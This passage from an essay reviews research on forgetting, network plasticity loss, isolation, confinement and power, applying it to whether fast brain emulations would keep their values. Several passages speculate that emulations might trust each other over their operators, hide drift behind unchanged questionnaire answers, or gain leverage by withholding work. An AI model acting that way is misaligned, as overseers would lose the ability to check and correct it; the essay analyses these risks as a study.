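People strengthen the memories they use, so real forgetting isn't random and could spare some of what matters most. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that an English speaker's entire knowledge of the language takes up about 12.5 million bits, which would take less than four months to learn at Landauer's rate. An emulation that spoke English every day would hardly lose it, even in a crowded brain.

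A commitment may depend on memories that are used much less often than the commitment itself. A judge might refuse all gifts because a gift once ruined a colleague she admired. After 600 years as an emulation, she may have forgotten the colleague. If people offer her gifts every week, she will probably keep refusing out of habit. Former students tend to remember the concepts from a course longer than the names, so she may also remember the general principle. But she would no longer know why she had adopted it, and she might find it harder to answer a clever argument for an exception or to recognise a new kind of bribe. She could completely forget a promise that matters only once a century.

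She could try to preserve the memory by recalling it regularly, but she might gradually come to remember her retellings instead of the original. If each retelling kept 99 percent of the details from the one before, about 37 percent would remain after a hundred retellings.

### Artificial networks that stop learning

Artificial neural networks are a clearer example of a system that becomes rigid without ageing. They learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. Engineers have long known that training a network on a new task can overwrite what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Some networks also become worse at learning anything new, a problem called loss of plasticity.

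*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), the preprint of work that Dohare and colleagues published in 2024, showed this by training networks on thousands of image-recognition tasks, one after another. The loss could be severe. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that networks trained to play video games by two standard methods could also lose their ability to learn when the game kept changing.

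Part of the cause may be a common type of unit that passes on positive signals and otherwise outputs zero. If training pushes such a unit to output zero for every input, the error signal can no longer adjust its connections, and the unit may stay that way permanently. The video-game researchers replaced these units with ones that pass on the positive and negative parts of a signal separately, so one part usually stays active. This reduced the loss of plasticity, but the networks still overwrote their earlier learning.

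*Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that linear networks, whose output is a weighted sum of their inputs, do not lose plasticity. Such networks are too simple for most purposes, so the paper looks for a balance between learning complex patterns and continuing to learn. Researchers still debate what causes plasticity loss. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) draws on work whose explanations include dormant units and how sharply a network's errors change as its connections change.

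These experiments show that a learning system can become rigid through learning alone, even on perfect hardware. They can't be used to estimate how long this would take in an emulation, because brains learn by different rules and people's literacy can keep improving for decades. An emulation would copy the brain's rules, which have to work for a human lifetime but have never been tested over 500 years. The experiments apply much more closely to an imitation built on a language model, which is itself an artificial network. If its developers kept training it on each day's events, it could both become rigid and overwrite what it had learned earlier.

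### Would a rigid mind keep its values?

A mind could well lose flexibility while its values stay the same. In the word-pair simulation, familiar associations remained easy to learn while contrary ones became harder. If a source has spent fifty years finding that honesty earns people's trust, and the emulation keeps having the same experience, a few profitable lies should have less and less influence on it. This protection against drift would grow stronger with time.

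The effect, however, depends on what the emulation experiences. If a mind spent three centuries dealing with dishonest clients, the same process would strengthen its contempt for clients. If its values had already shifted by the time it became rigid, later good experiences would not easily shift them back. Hanson's forecast that old emulations become inflexible is therefore reassuring only if they become inflexible before their values drift.

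A mind that has difficulty learning can still lose old knowledge. The video-game experiments suggest that loss of plasticity and overwriting are separate problems, since the new units reduced the loss of plasticity but did not eliminate overwriting. A mind could similarly struggle to form new commitments while the memories behind its old ones continued to fade.

A rigid mind can also do harm with its values intact. An emulated doctor who still cares about her patients but cannot absorb new evidence about a drug may keep prescribing it after it has proved dangerous. A test of her values would show no drift, even though her rigidity was harming her patients.

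## People isolated or confined for months, years and decades

An emulation's surroundings could change it, as could the amount of experience it accumulates. Running at 1,000 times human speed, it could spend a subjective decade alone in less than four calendar days. The closest human evidence comes from volunteers in laboratories and polar stations, and from prisoners. Most volunteers who live in small, carefully selected groups get through a year or more with modest changes. Prisoners in solitary confinement report more distress and hostility than other prisoners and harm themselves more often, though researchers disagree about how much isolation contributes to these differences. Hardly any studies of these groups measured values.

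### Students with nothing to see or do

In 1954, the psychologists Bexton, Heron and Scott of McGill University described an experiment in which they paid 22 male students 20 dollars a day to lie on a bed, getting up only to eat and use the toilet. Translucent goggles let in light but no shapes, gloves and cardboard cuffs limited what the students could feel, and a foam pillow and steady background noise masked other sounds. Few lasted more than two or three days. They had trouble concentrating and did worse on simple tests of reasoning. Many began to see things that weren't there, from dots and patterns to whole scenes, including a procession of squirrels with sacks over their shoulders. Some felt confused and tired for up to a day after they left.

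The lack of stimulation is the most likely cause of these effects, although some students may have expected something strange to happen. Captivity can't explain the effects, because the students had volunteered and could stop whenever they liked.

Heron's 1957 article *The Pathology of Boredom* describes how researchers played the students recorded talks arguing that ghosts and other supernatural phenomena are real. The talks changed the opinions of isolated students more than those of students who heard them in ordinary conditions, and for days afterwards some of the isolated students were afraid of seeing ghosts. If isolation has a similar effect on an emulation, whoever controls the few messages it receives could have an unusual influence over its beliefs.

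Later laboratory studies of confinement have generally let people see, hear and work normally. According to *Brains in space*, most have lasted less than 60 days, so the evidence on longer periods comes mainly from expeditions and a few simulated space missions.

### Antarctic winters

People who spend the winter at an Antarctic station live with the same small crew for months and usually can't leave. *Psychological Effects of Polar Expeditions* (Palinkas and Suedfeld, 2008) reports that expedition members often sleep badly, think less clearly, feel low and quarrel. About 5 percent meet the criteria for a psychiatric disorder. Some members also benefit, for example by becoming more self-sufficient. Since stations screen applicants, these findings probably understate how badly unselected people would do.

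Isolation may also affect the brain physically. In a 2019 study, Stahn and colleagues scanned nine people before and after 14 months at Germany's Neumayer III station in Antarctica. *Sensory Deprivation and the Brain* reports that the dentate gyrus, which helps form new memories, shrank by about 7 percent. Levels of a protein that supports neurons also fell, as did performance in spatial processing and selective attention. At Concordia, another Antarctic station, crew members lost grey matter in several regions but had partly recovered it five months after the mission.

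Isolation is only one possible cause. Concordia is 3,230 metres above sea level, so the thin air could be another. *Hippocampal Volumetric Changes in Astronauts Following a Mission* (Batool, Jaswal and colleagues, 2025) found shrinkage in the hippocampus, which contains the dentate gyrus, in 17 astronauts after six months in orbit, but they had also been weightless. Stress could be a factor in both settings. *COVID-19—The largest isolation study in history* explains that the hippocampus is especially vulnerable to stress because it has a high density of receptors for stress hormones.

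An emulation would suffer this kind of loss only if its designers had modelled stress hormones and their effects on neurons. If they left those effects out, the emulation would respond to stress differently from the person it was copied from.

### A simulated flight to Mars

In *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* (2014), Basner, Dinges and colleagues studied six men aged 27 to 38 who lived in sealed modules in Moscow for 520 days. The men had 550 cubic metres of space and regular work, and their communication with mission control was delayed for most of the mission. They had trained together, were paid and could leave at any time, but all six stayed to the end.

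Weekly questionnaires showed little distress on average, but the men differed greatly. One reported symptoms of depression in 93 percent of weeks, although they were usually slight. Another developed insomnia that worsened during the mission, and he made most of the crew's errors on a test of alertness. A third man's sleep shifted to a cycle of about 25 hours, so he was often awake while the others slept, and a fourth began to split his sleep between night and day. The other two showed no disturbance.

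Stable differences between the men accounted for 55 percent of the variation in their answers, and most problems appeared early. A project choosing whom to emulate might therefore learn something from confining the candidates for a few months, though a short trial could also mislead. *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement* notes that in a 105-day pilot for the same project, with a different crew, stress levels and sleep patterns did not change.

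The man who reported depression had scored lowest on a pre-mission questionnaire that measures the wish to make a good impression, so some of the others may have hidden their troubles. The crew was also too small to rule out a high risk. If each man had had a 39 percent chance of a breakdown, a crew of six would still have avoided one about 5 percent of the time. The published study doesn't follow the men's moods after they left, but brain scans after the mission showed changes in the white matter of the right temporoparietal junction, according to *A review of alterations to the brain during spaceflight*.

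An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would live through the whole 520 days overnight, in twelve and a half hours.

### The pandemic as a natural experiment

The COVID-19 pandemic restricted the social lives of millions of people who, unlike Antarctic winter crews, had not volunteered for isolation. Sutin, Luchetti and colleagues (2020), in *Change in five-factor model personality traits during the acute phase*, tested 2,137 American adults in early February 2020 and again during the first national restrictions. Neuroticism fell slightly, although the researchers had expected it to rise.

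A larger study, *Differential personality change earlier and later in the coronavirus pandemic* (Sutin, Stephan and colleagues, 2022), used a panel of 7,109 American adults who answered a Big Five questionnaire before the pandemic and again during it. In 2020, neuroticism was about 0.1 SD below its pre-pandemic level, and the other traits had not changed. Among people tested in 2021 or early 2022, neuroticism was no longer lower, but extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness had each fallen by about 0.1 SD, which is roughly how much they normally change in a decade.

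Adults under 30 changed the most, with conscientiousness falling by about 0.2 SD and neuroticism rising by about 0.1 SD. Among people aged 65 or over, none of the five traits in 2021–22 differed significantly from its earlier level. This is mildly encouraging for a project that scans older people, but older adults may have changed less because many had no job or education for the pandemic to disrupt.

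Sutin and colleagues warn against attributing the changes to the pandemic alone, because the same period included large protests and sharp political conflict. The people tested in 2020 were also different from those tested later, and the data end in February 2022, so the study can't show whether the traits recovered. Most participants were not truly isolated, since they could still telephone friends and many lived with their families. If the pattern is real, an early check can be misleading. Someone who tested these adults only in the first few months would have concluded that the disruption made them slightly calmer and changed nothing else.

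### Long prison sentences

Long-term prisoners lose their work and much of their family life, but most still live among other people. In *Behavior and Adaptation in Long-Term Prison Inmates*, Zamble (1992) followed 25 Canadian prisoners for more than seven years from the start of their sentences. He found no general deterioration, and their emotional state improved. Many had withdrawn from the prison's wider social life and spent their time alone or with a few friends.

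Hulley, Crewe and Wright (2016), in *Re-examining the Problems of Long-Term Imprisonment*, interpret this kind of adaptation less optimistically. They surveyed 294 men serving very long life sentences received at age 25 or under, and interviewed 126 men. As in earlier research, men at different stages of their sentences mostly named the same problems as the most and least severe. But Hulley and colleagues argue that coping with such a sentence fundamentally changes a person's self, even when it does not make them ill.

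The two interpretations can both be true, and the difference matters for an emulation. Suppose a trusting prisoner learns that trust gets him hurt. After ten years, he expects nothing from anyone and sleeps well. He would score better on a questionnaire about anxiety and depression, but people who knew him before might say he had lost something important. An emulation could similarly adapt to solitude by ceasing to care about company. Its operators would see its distress fall and might conclude that the danger had passed.

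Prison may also weaken self-control. Meijers, Harte and colleagues (2018), in *Reduced Self-Control after 3 Months of Imprisonment*, tested 130 men during their first week in an Amsterdam remand prison and retested 37 of them three months later. When the men bet points on which colour of box hid a token, their average stake rose from 51 to 61 percent of the points available. Their reaction times also became more variable, a sign of poorer attention. Their planning improved, perhaps because they had practised the test, and five other measures showed no reliable change.

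The study had no comparison group, so the men may have bet more boldly just because they knew the game. Meijers and colleagues suggest that prison weakens self-control by making few demands on it. Staff make most decisions, and the men estimated that they spent six and a half daytime hours in bed. If this is right, an emulation whose operators made all its choices might lose some of the self-control that led them to select its source.

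### Solitary confinement

Prisoners in solitary confinement spend 22 to 24 hours a day alone in a cell. *Shrinking the footprint of the criminal legal system* reports that American prisons and jails held about 48,000 people this way in 2021. A tenth of them had been in solitary for three years, and some prisoners remain there for decades.

The clinical evidence for severe harm comes largely from interviews. In 1983, the psychiatrist Stuart Grassian described 14 prisoners who were suing over their conditions in solitary. They had distorted perceptions, disturbed moods, difficulty thinking and poor impulse control, and these symptoms subsided after they left. In *Mental Health Issues in Long-Term Solitary and “Supermax” Confinement*, the psychologist Haney (2003) found that 100 prisoners in a high-security isolation unit had more anxiety, social withdrawal and irrational anger than adults in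 the general population. *Prisoners of Solitude* recounts interviews with 63 segregated prisoners in England, more than half of whom reported at least three symptoms from a list that included anger, insomnia and self-harm.

These studies can't easily separate the effects of isolation from those of prison itself or of pre-existing illness. Staff may be more likely to isolate prisoners who are already mentally ill. Haney told PBS that he often gained access to prisons through court cases, although he chose representative samples when he could. Haney (2009) concedes that there is no single perfect study but argues that more than four decades of research show a consistent pattern of harm. In *The Psychological Effects of Solitary Confinement* (2018), he traces that pattern back to the early nineteenth century. Repeated findings like these are evidence of harm, but they are less persuasive when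 many of the studies share the same weakness.

O'Keefe, Klebe and colleagues (2013) tried to remove that weakness in *A Longitudinal Study of Administrative Segregation* by testing the same 270 men in Colorado repeatedly over a year. Some were in administrative segregation, alone for about 23 hours a day, while others were in ordinary prisons or a prison for people with serious mental illness. About every three months, the men rated how much each of 53 symptoms had troubled them in the past week. Average symptoms eased slightly in every group, mostly near the beginning. The segregated men's symptoms changed much as everyone else's did, though the researchers had expected them to get worse.

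#### The dispute over the Colorado study

Solitary Watch (2026), which campaigns against solitary confinement, quotes Haney's objection that the "comparison groups were not comparable". The researchers could not assign men to segregation at random. During the year, some men also left segregation and some of the ordinary prisoners entered it, which would make any harm from isolation harder to detect. In *Reflections on Colorado’s Administrative Segregation Study*, O'Keefe accepts these limits but rejects the claim that prisoners would not admit to symptoms on paper. The participants reported far more symptoms than people outside prison.

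Critics also object that the men had spent an average of 30 days in segregation before their first test, so isolation might already have harmed them. But Luigi, Dellazizzo and colleagues (2020), in *Shedding Light on “the Hole”*, point out that the ordinary prisoners had also waited in segregation before their hearings. If continued isolation was harmful, the men who returned to ordinary prison should have improved more than those who stayed in segregation. They did not, but the groups later mixed, which weakens this reply too.

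The study may have found little decline partly because the conditions were less empty than in other prisons. After about a week, the men could have a television. Each cell had an intercom, officers looked in every 30 minutes, and prisoners had to complete three televised courses before they could leave. O'Keefe advises against applying the results to harsher prisons. The results also don't extend to much longer periods, because the study covered only one year and the men stayed in segregation for two years on average. Tests three months apart could also have missed short crises.

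#### What the pooled studies show

A 2016 meta-analysis found that administrative segregation caused small to moderate harm, no greater than the general effect of imprisonment. But according to Luigi and colleagues, 48 to 67 percent of its results on psychological symptoms came from the Colorado study. In their own analysis, they gave that study the same weight as others and used only its first three months. Across five studies with 4,517 people, prisoners who had been in solitary scored 0.45 standard deviations (SD) higher on psychological symptoms than other prisoners, so the average prisoner who had been in solitary had more symptoms than about 67 percent of those who had not. Hostility and aggression were 0.38 SD higher.

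Their wider review covers rarer and more serious outcomes. In two studies that adjusted for earlier mental illness, prisoners in solitary were 1.6 and 6.9 times as likely to harm themselves as other prisoners. In a study of more than 229,000 former prisoners, those who had been in solitary were 1.8 times as likely as the others to die by suicide within a year of release, after adjusting for age, criminal history, mental health treatment and other factors.

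Some unmeasured difference between the prisoners could still explain part of these results, but isolation probably harms many prisoners, some of them severely. Researchers know far less about the effect of time. Luigi and colleagues could not relate the harm to the length of confinement because too few studies recorded it. In one study, prisoners who had spent longer in solitary were more hostile. In another, which lasted up to three months, ordinary prisoners recovered from depression while isolated ones did not. Some people have spent decades in solitary, but none of these studies tested prisoners repeatedly over that long a period.

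The rise in hostility is the finding that most resembles drift, because someone who comes to see other people as enemies has probably changed in values as well as mood. A hostile emulation, like a distrustful one, might avoid the people who could change its view.

### Choice, purpose, company, stimulation and an end date

Several differences between these settings could explain why some people cope so much better than others.

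| Setting | Choice | Purpose | Company | Stimulation | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGill students | yes | pay | almost none | almost none | could stop at any time |
| Antarctic winter | yes | research and station work | small crew | work, monotonous surroundings | known, but no early exit |
| Mars simulation | yes | research | five crewmates | work and experiments | known, and could leave early |
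| Long prison sentence | no | little | other prisoners | limited | many years away |
| Colorado segregation | no | earning a return to ordinary prison | brief contact with staff | television and courses | unknown |

Every pair of rows differs in more than one condition, so the table can't show which condition matters most. The McGill students' results suggest that having chosen isolation and being able to leave easily do not protect people who have almost no stimulation. The Colorado prisoners had no choice and little company, but they had television and courses, and they showed no measurable decline over a year.

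Nobody left the Mars simulation, whose crew had trained together. In an earlier Moscow experiment, three crews who had not trained together shared a facility for up to 240 days, and one man left on day 63, probably because of a conflict at a New Year's celebration. Knowing each other beforehand may have helped the Mars crew, though two experiments are too few to be sure.

The reason for confinement may matter too. *Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement* reports on 30 American federal prisoners, ten isolated as punishment, ten in administrative confinement and ten in the general prison population. Those being punished reported the most distress. They may have been more distressed before they broke the rules, but knowing that the isolation was meant to hurt them may also have added to their distress.

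An emulation running alone would probably have some of these protections. Its source would presumably have volunteered, and the emulation would remember doing so. But the Mars crew could also change their minds, so the emulation's consent would be comparable to theirs only if it could stop itself. If an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed asked to stop just after its operators had gone home, and they came back 16 hours later, it would have waited 1.8 subjective years.

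The emulation would also have a purpose, as long as its work continued. The Mars crew rated their workload lower after the first quarter of the mission, and Basner and colleagues recommend planning for boredom. A fast emulation could go much longer without work. If a human expert took an eight-hour day to check its latest design, the emulation would be idle for 333 subjective days unless it had something else to do or its operators paused it.

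Operators could easily set an end date, but an emulation might wait much longer for it than any human would. The Mars crew knew they would be out in 17 months. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience a one-year project as a thousand years, which might feel little different from having no end date. Its operators could divide the project into shorter stretches, with a real opportunity to stop after each one.

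### How slow human company would be

Company is harder to provide, because a fast emulation would wait subjective hours for even a prompt human reply. If a person spoke at 150 words a minute to an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, each word would last nearly seven minutes for the emulation, and a twenty-word sentence would last more than two hours.

Letters would work better than speech. If a friend took an hour to read a letter and reply, the emulation would wait about six weeks for the answer, much as someone in the eighteenth century might wait for mail from overseas. But when the friend went home for the night, the emulation would hear nothing for nearly two years. After a calendar year, the friend would be one year older and the emulation a thousand years older. They would have less and less in common, even if both still valued the friendship.

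Operators could instead slow the emulation to human speed for conversations. It would then experience them normally, but it would lose much of the benefit of running fast. If it talks to people for *h* hours in each subjective day of 24 hours, and otherwise runs at *s* times human speed, its overall speed is:

overall speed = 24 / (*h* + (24 − *h*)/*s*)

| Live human conversation per subjective day | Overall speed if otherwise running at 100 times | Overall speed if otherwise running at 1,000 times |
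|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 1,000 |
| 10 minutes | 59 | 126 |
| 1 hour | 20 | 23 |
| 4 hours | 5.7 | 6.0 |

An hour of conversation per subjective day cuts the faster emulation's overall speed from 1,000 to 23 times human speed. Better hardware would hardly help, because an emulation that talks for that long each subjective day can never exceed 24 times human speed. A project in an arms race would therefore be under pressure to reduce the conversations. If the emulation slowed down to talk for only one hour per calendar day, it would live for 2.6 years between conversations.

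Pausing the emulation whenever it waits for an answer would remove the experience of waiting and reduce overall speed by a similar amount. This would work well for occasional questions, but it would not provide regular company for an emulation that worked for years between questions.

### Simulated surroundings and other emulations

An emulation's simulated surroundings could include rooms, weather, seasons and objects to handle, which would supply much of what the McGill students lacked. Regular daylight might prevent the sleep problems of the Mars crew, who had clocks and a fixed timetable but no natural light. An emulation that read a book a day for a thousand years would need 365,000 books, far fewer than a large library holds. But at 1,000 times human speed, it would receive only one day's news every 2.7 subjective years, and the outside world would hardly change in that time.

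Artificial companions might provide some conversation. A language model would need to produce about 2,500 words a second to talk at a natural pace with an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed. But such companions might be a poor substitute for people if the emulation knew that nothing it did could hurt or help anyone. The emulation could get used to ignoring its companions' wishes, and its source would not want it to treat humans that way.

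Other emulations running at the same speed would be better company. They could disagree, need help and notice when someone was behaving strangely. Running an emulation with five companions would take about six times the hardware of running it alone, but the companions could also work. The operators would have to choose them carefully, because copies of one person would share that person's blind spots, at least at first, and strangers might quarrel, as the crews in the earlier Moscow experiment did.

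A group that gets on well could still grow apart from the humans outside. The Mars crew reported 41 conflicts with mission control and only eight with one another, probably in part because controllers gave the instructions and messages took time to arrive. Emulations would face the same conditions with much longer delays, and after a few subjective decades they might trust one another far more than the people they worked for.

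Six isolated emulations might not notice how much they had changed. In discussing the pandemic results, Sutin and colleagues point out that people rate their own personalities partly by comparing themselves with others. If all six emulations became colder towards human beings at the same rate, each could compare itself with the other five and sincerely report that it was as warm as ever.

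## What power and lasting advantage do to character

An emulation that did useful work at high speed would probably gain power over the people it worked for, even if nobody meant to give it any. In experiments with real money, people who control others' pay often take more for themselves, including many who have just said that a responsible leader would not. Evidence that power alters lasting traits or values is much weaker. The experiments are short, and in studies of real leaders it is hard to tell whether power changed them or they were already like that when they gained it.

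### Why a fast mind would have power

*Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson, 2003) defines power as the relative capacity to affect others by giving or withholding resources or by punishing them. It distinguishes power from status (respect that others grant), authority (power that comes with an institutional role) and dominance (behaviour aimed at gaining power). A person can have any of these without the others, and so could an emulation. An emulation with no office, no legal rights and no wish to control anyone would still have power over a hospital if the hospital could not run its drug trials without the emulation's analysis, because the emulation could withhold it.

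Sturm and Antonakis (2014), in *Interpersonal Power*, define power as having the discretion and the means to impose one's will on people who cannot do the same in return. Speed would add to both the discretion and the means. During a company board's one-hour lunch, an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would have six subjective weeks to prepare for the next round of negotiations. Human reviewers might need weeks to check a report it had written in under an hour, and until they finished, they would have to rely on its own account of what it had left out.

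An emulation's speed advantage would also last. Human leaders tire, grow old and face rivals who think as fast as they do. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed that answered to voters every four calendar years would live 4,000 subjective years between elections. It would lose its advantage only if it slowed down or others caught up.

In another respect, an emulation would be weaker than any human employee, because its operators could pause or delete it. The closest human parallel may be a royal adviser whom the king relied on for everything but could execute at any time. Psychologists have mostly studied people who either had power or lacked it, so their results may not apply well to this mixed position.

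### Kipnis's supervisors

In 1972 the psychologist David Kipnis asked 28 business students to supervise workers remotely in a simulated business. Half could raise or cut pay and transfer workers, while the others could only use persuasion. MacLellan (2013), in *Replication of Kipnis’ “Does Power Corrupt?”*, reports that the supervisors with these powers made 198 attempts to influence their workers and relied on persuasion in only 32. The design partly guarantees the difference between the groups, because the other supervisors had no alternative to persuasion.

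The supervisors' attitudes are more informative. Supervisors with powers rated their workers lower and were more likely to think the workers made an effort because of pay or other outside pressure. Those without powers were almost three times as likely to credit the workers' own motivation. When Kipnis asked the supervisors whether they would like to meet their workers for coffee, 35 percent of those with powers said yes, compared with 79 percent of the others. If each group had 14 students, that is 5 people against 11. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about once in 20 experiments.

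The result suggests one way power could change how an emulation sees people. A manager who gets work done by adjusting pay will tend to see the pay as the cause of the work, and may come to think the workers are lazy. An emulation that managed thousands of people through incentives could draw the same conclusion from its own success.

MacLellan searched for a published replication and asked specialists, but found none. In MacLellan's pilot study, which covered 28 attempts at leadership, students who had powers hardly ever used them. This might mean that management norms have changed since 1972, but the pilot was too small to be conclusive.

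### The approach theory and power priming

Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson proposed the most influential theory of how power affects people. They argue that power brings rewards and freedom, which activate a general tendency to pursue what they want. Powerful people should therefore be in a better mood, notice rewards more, think more automatically and show less restraint. A lack of power brings threats and constraints, which should make people watchful and inhibited. On this theory, an emulation that was both indispensable and easy to delete would be pushed toward both less restraint and more watchfulness.

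*The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025) pooled 1,712 results from 813 samples, with 269,534 participants, and concluded that the theory is "well-supported". Power was more strongly associated with approach than with inhibition, and seemed to influence behaviour largely through mood. Wei and Jiao (2024), in *Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*, pooled 245 samples and noted that some studies contradict the theory's predictions.

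Less restraint doesn't necessarily lead to worse conduct, since an uninhibited person may also be quicker to help. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 14,871 people briefly made to feel powerful or powerless, and found no significant overall effect on whether they helped others. In one experiment that MacLellan describes, students who played professors remembered more about an email exchange than those who played students, perhaps because they felt responsible for the outcome.

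Many experiments on power use priming, in which participants think about power before doing an apparently unrelated task, rather than giving anyone actual power. Most often, they write about a time when they had power over somebody else. In *From power to action*, Galinsky and colleagues (2003) assume that most people experience power at some time, and that it transforms them when they do. In a later experiment, people primed with power were more likely to draw a letter E on their foreheads so that it looked correct to themselves but backwards to anyone facing them. The researchers took this as a sign that power makes people worse at adopting others' perspectives.

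Attempts to repeat this kind of work have often failed. Many Labs 3, a large joint project, found no evidence for the 2006 paper's claim about perspectives, according to FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. FORRT's *Narrowing down to open up for other people's concerns* reports that a 2025 replication of a study on empathic concern found no difference between 136 people assigned to a powerful condition and 129 assigned to a powerless one. A replication of an experiment comparing power over others with personal independence partly reproduced the results on stereotyping but not those on approach, according to FORRT's *Differentiating Social and Personal Power*. FORRT's *Power Posing* lists two failed replications and one mixed one for expansive postures, which are also supposed to make people feel powerful. In one of the failed replications,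 the pose made people feel less powerful.

Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017), in *Ease of retrieval moderates the effects of power*, offer an explanation for such failed replications. In four experiments, the effects of recalling an experience of power shrank or reversed when participants found the memory hard to retrieve. This explanation may be right, but it makes the original claim harder to refute, because a failed replication can always be attributed to memories that were hard to retrieve.

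The priming method itself may explain the failed replications. *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* describes three preregistered studies in which only a carefully modified version of the writing task made people feel powerful. Together, the studies gave no evidence that feeling powerful makes people care less about their reputation. If priming often fails to make people feel powerful, failed replications are weak evidence about what real power does.

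They do weaken the pooled analyses, however. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) argues that in priming research generally, combining biased studies produces a biased average, however many studies there are. Some of the 1,712 results are probably biased, so their number alone is not a reason for confidence.

### Leaders who controlled real payoffs

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, gave people actual control over other people's money. In their first experiment, they randomly appointed 162 Swiss business students to lead either one or three anonymous followers in the same room. If a leader with one follower did nothing, the leader received 220 points and the follower 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or gain 50 points while the follower lost 60. Some leaders could also gain 150 points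 while the followers lost 180. The researchers converted the points into cash, and leaders earned about $16 on average for 15 minutes.

The table shows the estimated probability that a leader chose one of the two harmful options.

| | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
| Without the most harmful option | 39% | 61% |
| With the most harmful option | 59% | 78% |

Both forms of power raised the probability by about the same amount, and together they doubled it.

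The second experiment tested whether leaders would break a rule they had accepted. Before anyone knew who would lead, 270 students said which option a responsible leader should choose. About 81 percent named the default, 16 percent the generous option and 3 percent the harmful one. The researchers announced these results to everybody. Of the students in the final sample, 168 became leaders, and each made 15 decisions in three stages of five. All started with one follower. In the second stage, 72 randomly chosen leaders received two more followers, and in the third they could also choose the most harmful option.

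Among leaders who had not endorsed the harmful option beforehand, 47 percent of those with constant power never chose a harmful option in the last two stages, compared with 19 percent of those whose power had increased. The estimated probability that a leader would choose harm in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20 to 25 to 39 percent for leaders with growing power, but stayed between 13 and 15 percent for those with constant power.

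#### What the experiment changed besides power

This effect is large, but giving leaders more power also changed the temptation. The researchers kept the ratio of the leader's gain to the followers' total loss constant, so with three followers each one lost 20 points instead of 60. Some leaders may have found it easier to take a little from several people than a lot from one. Harmful choices increased most in the third stage, when the largest possible gain tripled. The increase in the second stage alone was on the edge of statistical significance. Because power and temptation usually come together in real life, the experiment may still be a fair guide to what leaders do, though it is a less certain guide to whether power itself corrupts.

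Bendahan and colleagues explain the behaviour with a simple model:

leader's benefit = money received − *c* × (amount taken beyond what the norm allows)

In the model, *c* is how bad it feels to break the norm, and it is assumed to fall as power grows. Suppose each step beyond the norm earns a leader 5 points. If each step also feels as bad as losing 6 points, she stops at the norm. If more power lowers that to 4, she gains by taking every step available. A small change in feeling can therefore cause a large change in conduct. The assumption that *c* falls comes from earlier psychology experiments, including the perspective-taking study that Many Labs 3 could not replicate.

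In this model the leader's opinion of what is right never changes. Bendahan and colleagues asked for that opinion before the game but don't report asking again afterwards, so the leaders may have still believed in the norm they broke. An emulation could likewise keep answering a values questionnaire as its source would, while its decisions became steadily more selfish.

#### Honesty and testosterone

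The leaders had completed a personality questionnaire weeks earlier. Those who scored higher on honesty made fewer harmful choices at the start, but honesty did not measurably slow the increase in harmful choices as leaders gained power. If this is right, selecting an honest source would give an emulation a better starting point but no special resistance to the effects of power. However, 168 leaders could easily be too few to detect a moderate protective effect, and they were business students with an average age of 21.

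Leaders with more testosterone in their saliva responded more strongly to power, and Mead and colleagues (2018) suspected that narcissism connects the two. According to the University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*, the researchers told each of 206 people that they had scored best on leadership tests, then made half of them boss of a group task and gave the rest equal control. Mead and colleagues report that power raised the entitled, exploitative side of narcissism among people with high testosterone. However, a score that rises just after someone becomes the boss may reflect a passing mood, and this study doesn't show whether the increase would last a year.

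The effects of power may spread beyond the setting in which a person holds it. *Does power corrupt the mind?* (Giurge and colleagues, 2019) varied leaders' power in a similar way and found more self-interest both inside and outside that setting, along with suggestive evidence that power over others weakens principled moral reasoning. *Being the boss* (Foulk) reports an experiment in ordinary workplaces that compared days when workers were led to feel powerful with days when they were not. On the powerful days, workers reported treating their colleagues more abusively and also felt that colleagues were ruder to them. An emulation that experienced both effects might treat its operators worse while sincerely believing that they had mistreated it first.

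### The Stanford prison experiment

In 1971 Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned healthy students to be guards or prisoners in a basement at Stanford University. The guards made prisoners do push-ups, restricted their use of the toilet and forced them to sleep on concrete. Zimbardo stopped the planned two-week experiment after six days. It became the best-known demonstration that ordinary people given power will abuse it.

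Le Texier (2019) examined the experiment's archives and interviewed 15 of its participants. His findings support an old criticism that the study had strong demand characteristics, which are cues that let participants guess what the researchers hope to see. He found that the guards had received precise instructions on how to treat the prisoners. *Rethinking the nature of cruelty* (Haslam, Reicher and Van Bavel, 2019) concludes that the experimenters directly encouraged guards to act tough. In-Mind's *Doing ill for ‘the greater good’* describes an 18-minute recording in which the student acting as warden urges a reluctant guard, John Mark, to be tougher and presents this as a contribution to prison reform.

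Zimbardo continued to defend the study, but it can't be used as evidence that power by itself makes people cruel. It had no comparison group of guards without instructions, and some guards resisted despite their instructions. The recording shows someone with authority trying to convince a hesitant person that harsh treatment served a good cause. An emulation's operators might likewise keep telling it that victory in an arms race justified harsh measures. If its conduct then changed, their persuasion might explain the change better than its power.

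### Power as a magnifier of character

A rival view is that power frees people to act on the character they already have. DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, tested this with a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment. They focused on moral identity, which is how central being a moral person is to someone's self-image. Feeling powerful was associated with more selfish behaviour in people with a weak moral identity, but less in those with a strong one.

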